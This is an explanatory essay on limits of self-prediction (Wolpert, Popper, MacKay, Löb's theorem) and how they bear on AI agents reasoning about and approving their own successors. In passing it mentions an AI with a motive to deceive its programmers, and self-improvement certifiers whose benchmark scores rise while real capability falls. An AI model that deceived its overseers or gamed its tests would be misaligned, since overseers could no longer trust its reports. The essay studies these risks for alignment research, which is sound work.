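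The theorem fails without independence, and Wolpert notes that two devices with linked setups can infer each other. The theorem also allows Alice to infer Bob if Bob doesn't infer Alice. Three devices can even infer one another in a circle if their setups are pairwise but not jointly independent. Wolpert suggests we could think of a device with an independent setup as having free will, so that two free agents cannot predict each other with guaranteed accuracy. But independence in this sense is a very weak condition, which even two machines with separate dials meet.

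Popper's identical predictors start in the same state, so Theorem 1 does not cover them, but a simpler result does. If the predictors always reach the same conclusion, they have the same conclusion function, so neither can infer the other, because neither can infer itself. Unlike Popper's argument, this one does not need to assume that calculation takes time.

Wolpert also has a result for devices that are sometimes wrong. A device scores 1 if it can answer both questions about the other's conclusion without error, and 0 if its best answers are on average no better than guesses. In the simplest case, where each device has two setups and all four combinations are equally likely, the product of the two scores cannot exceed 1/4. If Alice's device is perfect, Bob's scores 0. Both could score 1/2, which means each is right three times out of four.

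### Strong inference

Strong inference is Wolpert's counterpart to a universal Turing machine's ability to run any program on any input. Device A strongly infers device B if, for every setup of B and every yes-or-no question about B's conclusion, A has a setup that forces B into the given setup and guarantees that A answers the question correctly. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not their setups are independent.

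Wolpert's abstract sums this up as a limit of one strong inference device per universe. The body of the paper gives a narrower result, that there can be at most one "universal device", which strongly infers every other device under consideration and weakly infers every function. Wolpert jokingly calls this a monotheism theorem. Several devices could still each strongly infer some weaker device.

Strong inference bears more directly on self-prediction when the two devices are copies. Wolpert treats one computer at two different times as two devices, which are copies if the computer can carry out the same computations at both times. To strongly infer a copy, a device needs two setups for each of the copy's setups, one to answer whether the copy's conclusion is yes and one to answer whether it is no. A computer with 1,000 possible setups would therefore need at least 2,000. Only an infinite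 device can meet this requirement, so no finite computer can strongly infer itself at a later time.

However, some devices can weakly infer a copy of themselves, and Wolpert gives an example with just two setups on each side. A finite machine may therefore be able to answer questions about its later conclusion, even if it cannot do so for every way its later self might be set up.

### How much the theorems prove

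The theorems assume very little about physics and do not depend on chaos or quantum theory. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, adds that they hold even in a finite universe, and for agents who can compute more than any Turing machine or send signals faster than light. He also calls some of the proofs "almost trivial". The theorems' significance therefore depends almost entirely on whether the definition of inference is a good one.

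Most importantly, the definition requires the device to answer both "Is it yes?" and "Is it no?" with the same bit, read in the same way. In the example with four histories, anyone who knows the wiring can tell the colour of the opposite lamp by looking at the machine's lamp. If the definition let us choose how to read the machine's lamp for each quantity, the machine would infer both the opposite lamp and its own.

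Wolpert rejects a definition of this kind because it leaves open what the device's answer means. He argues that a scientist who has really observed something can answer any yes-or-no question about it. This is reasonable for a general-purpose predictor whose users need to know what "yes" stands for. It also means that the theorem limits what a device can correctly state in a fixed code, which is different from what someone could learn by examining it. Major Hume's observer relied on the same difference when he told the contrary man "porridge" and privately wrote down "prunes".

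Weak inference is also a worst-case standard, since a device fails if there is even one question it cannot answer correctly. The function −Y exists for every device, but it may be irrelevant to what the device's users want to know. A device that forecasts eclipses, for example, does not need to infer the opposite of its own display. And by part (ii) of Wolpert's Corollary 1, for any single function there is a device that infers it, provided there are more than two possible histories.

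The corollary offers limited reassurance because the standard for inference is easy to meet. Suppose that a device has two setups, both of which always produce the answer "no". A die lands on 1, 2 or 3 whenever setup A is used, and on 4, 5 or 6 whenever setup B is used. Setup A then guarantees a correct answer to "Is it a 5?", and setup B guarantees a correct answer to "Is it a 2?" By this standard, the device infers the result of the die without ever identifying it. The device in the corollary may be no better than this, and it need not be a machine that anyone could build. The low standard makes the impossibility theorems stronger, because a device that fails this test would also fail any stricter version.

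### Wolpert's criticism of MacKay and Popper

In a footnote, Wolpert acknowledges that MacKay's 1960 paper in *Mind* and Popper's section on self-prediction in *The Open Universe* had reached similar conclusions. He objects that both works are informal and deal only with prediction, and that MacKay and Popper unknowingly contradict established results in engineering.

The first two complaints are correct. The third is partly justified against MacKay, whom Wolpert quotes as claiming that a prediction of a person's future cannot account for the effect of that person's learning it. Wolpert replies that adaptive control theory and Bellman's equations refute this. An adaptive controller revises its model of a system while steering it. Bellman's equations define the value of a situation by the best action available and the value of the situation that action leads to, so a plan takes its own consequences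 into account. These methods do show that a calculation can allow for the effects of its result, as does MacKay's own example of the breathing rate.

But these methods work where a consistent solution exists, and none exists for a counter-predictor. Wolpert's proposition depends on such a case. The methods also don't affect MacKay's better argument, that a person who disbelieves a forecast of what she will choose may not be wrong to do so.

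Wolpert objects that some of Popper's assumptions, and the notion of "structurally identical predictors", are "formally meaningless". Popper did assume, without giving a formal account, that his predictor always answers a question that is explicit enough. No computer could do this for every well-defined question, because those include questions about halting. But the complaint about identical predictors is unfair. Two machines with the same program and starting state are an ordinary idea in computer science, and Wolpert's own paper formally defines when two devices are copies.

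### Whether a universe can simulate itself

Wolpert has since used Kleene's recursion theorem to prove that a computer inside a universe can simulate that whole universe, including the computer itself, if the universe meets two conditions (Wolpert 2024, *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*). First, a Turing machine could calculate the future of everything measurable in the universe, given enough information about its present state. Second, the universe can contain a computer able to run any program, with memory that its users can always extend. Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets both conditions.

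The simulated universe contains a computer that runs the same simulation, and so on without end. This resembles the regress in Popper's argument from self-description, but a finite program is enough to start it. The simulation does not give its users advance knowledge because, as Wolpert notes, they would see it fall behind their own universe after it had run for a while. A counter-predictor that relied on the simulation would receive the prediction of its own action only after it had acted.

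The users also could not settle every question about such simulations by calculation. Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, shows that if some computable functions have a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has the property. Wolpert uses the theorem to prove that many questions about simulation and self-simulation are undecidable.

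Self-simulation is consistent with the theorem that no device infers its own conclusion. A simulation can eventually produce a correct record of an answer the computer gave earlier, because the record and the answer are separate physical events. The theorem rules out only the case where a single answer must correctly report whether that same answer is "no".

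## Vingean reflection and what the limits imply for it

The builders of the chess computer Deep Blue could not foresee the moves it would play against Garry Kasparov, but they still had good reason to run it. As the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in *Vingean reflection*, they knew how the program searched through possible continuations, and could conclude from this that it would try to win and be good at it.

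In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the name Vingean reflection to an agent's reasoning about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. Their abstract, in MIRI's *New report* (2015), states what they call the Vingean principle, that a self-improving agent has to reason about its successors abstractly, because if it could foresee everything they would do, it would already be as intelligent as they are. The name comes from the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves.

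Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that if a system becomes superintelligent by modifying itself, its effects depend entirely on how well the original agent reasoned about the modifications. They compare a military drone with an artificial general that runs a whole war. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but the general has to invent strategies that nobody has listed beforehand.

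Standard decision theory doesn't help much here. Backward induction, for example, evaluates a plan by first working out every later choice, which the parent agent cannot do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that classical Bayesian theory also assumes an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs.

Yudkowsky's rule for reasoning without such foresight is to mention a successor's actions only inside quantifiers, which are expressions such as "every" and "some". The rule allows "Every move the chess program makes will be legal" but not "It will move its knight", which names a particular action. A programmer can prove the first statement from the code if the program checks each move against the rules before playing it. The parent would like to prove, similarly, that every action a successor takes in the real world will be safe.

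### Löb's theorem and the obstacle it creates

Suppose that an agent acts only on proofs. It uses a formal theory T, and takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe. It now considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. From the successor's code, the parent can show that

for every action *b*, if the successor takes *b*, then T proves that *b* is safe.

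To conclude that *b* is safe, the parent also needs to prove, for every *b*, that if T proves *b* safe, then *b* is safe. Löb's theorem limits when it can prove this, even though the parent already relies on T for its own decisions. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. The theorem holds for the same kinds of theory as Gödel's theorems. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains informally that a proof system cannot show that its own proofs of a claim would be reliable unless it can already prove the claim.

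Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" but does not prove φ.
2. Then adding "not φ" to T gives a consistent theory, T+.
3. T+ proves that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true.
4. If T does not prove φ, then T+ is consistent. T+ can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
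5. Gödel's theorem rules this out, so T must prove φ after all.

Suppose the successor controls three valves, and opening the third floods the building. If the parent could prove that T is trustworthy about the third valve, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that opening it is safe. If the parent could prove the same about every action, T would prove every action safe, and requiring a proof would no longer rule anything out. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

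The parent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker theory, which T can prove reliable. But the successor then has to give its own successor an even weaker theory. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions two ways to construct an endless line of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. It calls both constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor".

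Other designs let an agent trust its future self too easily. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button, and can prove each day that its future self will make sure it gets pressed. The agent can then put off pressing it every day and never do so, which is the procrastination paradox. *Vingean Reflection*, a write-up of a MIRI workshop, reports that some designs avoid both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle. However, some of these agents must rewrite themselves at every step to stay trustworthy, and others trust an exact copy of themselves for only some of their goals.

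The write-up also shows that an agent can have this trouble with its own past proofs. For example, an agent might prove a difficult theorem, write it in a notebook, and read the entry a week later. It can infer that it once proved the theorem, but it cannot infer from this that the theorem is true.

Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. The obstacles also do not depend on the details of arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they contain sentences about themselves, and proposes two replacements.

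### How the earlier limits bear on a successor

Popper's time limit applies to a machine predicting its equal, because neither of two identical machines can finish before the other. A more capable successor is unpredictable for the simpler reason that foreseeing its choices would require matching its ability. Deep Blue's programmers could in principle have worked out its moves from the code with pencil and paper, but the match would have been over long before they finished. This difficulty doesn't involve self-reference, and it has exceptions, since a weak player can often foresee a grandmaster's forced recapture.

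Popper's limit applies when an agent thinks about its own future thoughts. Yudkowsky describes a chess player deciding whether to spend another minute on a move. The player can't know beforehand what the minute will produce, but would spend it only if they expected the extra thought to be aimed at winning.

MacKay's limit applies only if the successor learns the forecast and reacts to it. A parent can often keep its forecast private, though an agent that modifies itself may pass the forecast on with the rest of its memory. Even then, a forecast that every action will be safe is correct whether or not the successor accepts it, provided the successor checks each action regardless of what it believes about itself.

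The danger is greater if the successor treats the forecast as a substitute for checking. The workshop write-up considers an agent that saves effort by copying an action it has seen an identical agent choose, since such agents act only when they have proved an action safe. A commenter objected that a reliable predictor could tell the agent that it was about to take some action. The agent would infer that the action was safe and take it, whatever it was. The forecast would be a fixed point even though nobody had checked the action. To prevent this, the write-up requires the other agent to have reached its decision on its own.

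Wolpert's theorem shows that every device fails to infer some function, but that function need not be the successor's safety. The theorem prevents the parent from correctly judging whether its successor is safe only if the successor's safety depends on the parent's verdict in a way that makes the verdict false.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a successor of this kind in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. Their "certifier" is a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. An agent scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The current agent scores 0. The proposed replacement obtains its own text by Kleene's theorem, runs the certifier on that text, and outputs 0 if accepted and 1 if rejected. The replacement is therefore an improvement exactly when the certifier rejects it, so no certifier can accept all improvements and nothing else.

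This replacement is a counter-predictor, like the program that lights whichever lamp was not predicted. But for the parent, rejecting a good update is a less serious mistake than approving a bad one. A certifier that rejects every doubtful update will miss some improvements but never approve a bad update. Wolpert's standard requires correct answers to both "Is it safe?" and "Is it unsafe?", which is more than a cautious parent needs.

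The Löbian obstacle is distinct from these three limits. Even if the parent had unlimited time, kept its forecast secret and chose a successor whose safety did not depend on the verdict, Löb's theorem would still prevent the parent from proving that its own theory is trustworthy in general. The obstacle would disappear if the parent could foresee each of the successor's actions and prove each one safe, because it would then not need to trust the theory in general.

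The most similar argument in the earlier literature is Popper's argument from Gödel, since Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction. But an agent that has to approve its successors by proof cannot simply respond to questions about its own consistency with an error message, which is what Rummens and Cuypers suggested Popper's predictor could do.

The link between this research and the work of Popper and MacKay is an analogy drawn afterwards. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a paper about agents that trust their later selves, cites neither of them. Moser and colleagues do not cite them either, and trace their proofs to Kleene and to Rice's theorem. Still, two ideas in the theory of agents have the same structure as the older arguments.

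### Acting against proofs about oneself

An agent can take $5 or $10. Suppose it takes the $5 whenever it finds a proof in its theory T that it will, and T can prove that it behaves this way. Then T proves "if T proves that the agent takes the $5, the agent takes the $5". By Löb's theorem, T proves that the agent takes the $5, so the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that the same reasoning can make such an agent take any action.

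The trouble arises because a statement of the form "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Once the agent has proved that it will not take the $10, it can also prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", so the $5 looks better. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes the opposite error, in which an agent proves that it will not follow a certain policy and then concludes that this policy would lead to the best possible outcome.

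The agent can avoid this problem by following a rule to take any action that it proves it will not take. If T proved that the agent would leave the $10, the agent would take it, and T would have proved something false. So if T proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the agent never has to apply the rule. It can then compare the two sums without having already proved which it will choose.

This keeps the agent's options open in MacKay's sense. The agent is not unconditionally bound to accept a forecast that rules out one of its actions, because if it proved the forecast, it would take that action and make the forecast false. An observer who uses a stronger theory may still be able to prove that the agent takes the $10, just as MacKay's detached observer could know what the chooser was about to do.

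But if the successor applies the rule to every action and searches long enough for proofs, a parent with the same sound theory can never prove that the successor will avoid a particular disaster, because the successor would respond to the proof by causing the disaster. A designer would have to restrict the rule to actions that are acceptable in any case.

### Reflective oracles

The game theorist Ken Binmore argued that a machine that knows its opponent's program can predict the opponent perfectly, but not while also playing the game. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) quote him in *Reflective Oracles* and propose a way to avoid this problem. They imagine an oracle that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than *p*?", where M may also consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If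 the two are equal, it may answer at random.

A machine can query an oracle about whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*.

- If 1 − *q* were above one half, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then *q* = 1, and the machine would never output 1.
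- If 1 − *q* were below one half, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then *q* = 0, and the machine would always output 1.
- If 1 − *q* is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random. With *q* = 1/2, everything fits.

This is the same calculation as for the pollster whose forecast *p* produces the result 1 − *p*. Randomising turns a discontinuous choice, like that of Barrow's diner, into a continuous one with a fixed point. The oracle gives the correct odds but can't predict which output the machine will produce on a given run.

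Fallenstein and colleagues prove that rational agents with access to such an oracle play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, each player chooses heads half the time.

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. But Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that some are "limit computable", which means a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right values, though it cannot compute how close they are. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives all players access to the same oracle, which ends the regress in which each player predicts the others' predictions.

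Kusum also uses these oracles to study forecasts that cover only part of what happens. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule that a program could compute. An ideal predictor with a reflective oracle still learns the rule for the even-numbered bits. This is encouraging for Vingean reflection, since it shows that a predictor can learn a regularity in a process it can't predict as a whole.

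### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to describe agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can learn about others from its own actions. If it plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, so it can rationally cooperate.

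Self-prediction doesn't guarantee self-trust. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes an agent on an island that wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but it plans only one step ahead and treats its later actions as uncertain. It may therefore stay on shore for fear that it will choose to sink once it is in the water. An agent that planned the whole trip would jump in, but it could not account for the chance of damaged hardware changing its actions on the way. Wyeth offered a theorem that enough self-trust leads to nearly optimal behaviour, but later marked the proof as broken.

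In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It revises these probabilities like prices in a market that no efficient trader can exploit without limit. In the long run, it relies on its own later probabilities without first working through the reasoning that leads to them. For example, conditional on later giving a statement a probability above 90%, it gives the statement at least about 90% now.

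Demski and colleagues want to extend this kind of trust from beliefs to decisions, but report that logical induction does not yet support the decision theory they need. Their own theorems concern agents that maximise expected utility. In the most relevant one, the agent knows that it will later choose the actions with the highest expected utility, but not which actions these will be. Such an agent never strictly prefers to make a self-modification that fixes a single future choice.

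That is a Vingean result, but it requires the strong assumption that the agent's estimate of how well its later choice will turn out is at least as high as if it had already found the best action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

### Self-modifications that must carry proofs

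Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin 2026) describes a small working system with a similar requirement. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change to the system's programming language, but must supply a proof that existing programs will keep their results. The proof checker Lean then verifies it.

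One accepted change lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that "(2 3 4)" gives 24, while "(+ 1 2)" still gives 3. Its proof covers every existing program without listing them, as the quantifier rule requires. The system rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result, because no valid proof of it could exist. Lean's core is outside the system it checks, so the system never has to prove that its own proofs are reliable, and people have to trust Lean on other grounds.

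Moser and colleagues show that, for their score, a certifier that accepts only proved improvements never approves a bad update but misses infinitely many good ones. A program could list every update with a valid proof, but no program could list every true improvement, because confirming that the current agent scores 0 may require showing that it runs for ever.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that developers of practical self-improving systems have mostly replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates and benchmarks. A certifier that tests a limited number of candidates under a time limit can reliably find one with a better test score, but Moser and colleagues show that over several rounds the agent can lose the ability to solve some tasks, even without any attempt to deceive the certifier. Suppose an agent can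 solve ten tasks, but too slowly for any to count. Each update makes it fast enough at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, its test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, doubts that stable self-improvement deserves a central place in AI safety. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an AI that shares our values and estimates quantities as well as we do. If it considers building a successor, it can estimate how good the outcome would be as it would any other quantity, so it should weigh the risks correctly without a special theory of self-trust. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or can safely leave it to such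 an AI.

Christiano adds that people trust themselves because they have seen how often they were right, not because of an axiom, and that they change their minds when they learn more. An agent could likewise treat its own judgements as the opinions of a wise colleague. He also expects the original system to need few major changes before its successors make it obsolete, since ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by more than 13. Earlier versions could watch later ones at work and check that each change did what it should.

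Soares and Fallenstein answer this kind of objection, though without naming Christiano. They agree that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about its successors. But human designers make mistakes, and because so much depends on how the agent reasons about successors, they think it prudent to check that reasoning specifically. They also think it risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is. For example, an AI with a motive to deceive its programmers could not safely take over the work of making AI tolerant of programmers' errors.

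Christiano argues convincingly that the Löbian obstacle is not a barrier for every agent, since it arises from demanding proof. People hire experts whose decisions they can't foresee, based on evidence of character and past results. But his argument assumes an AI that already shares our values and judges its successors well. Designers would have to establish both before letting it approve a successor, and good test results are weaker evidence when a successor can do things its predecessors could not.
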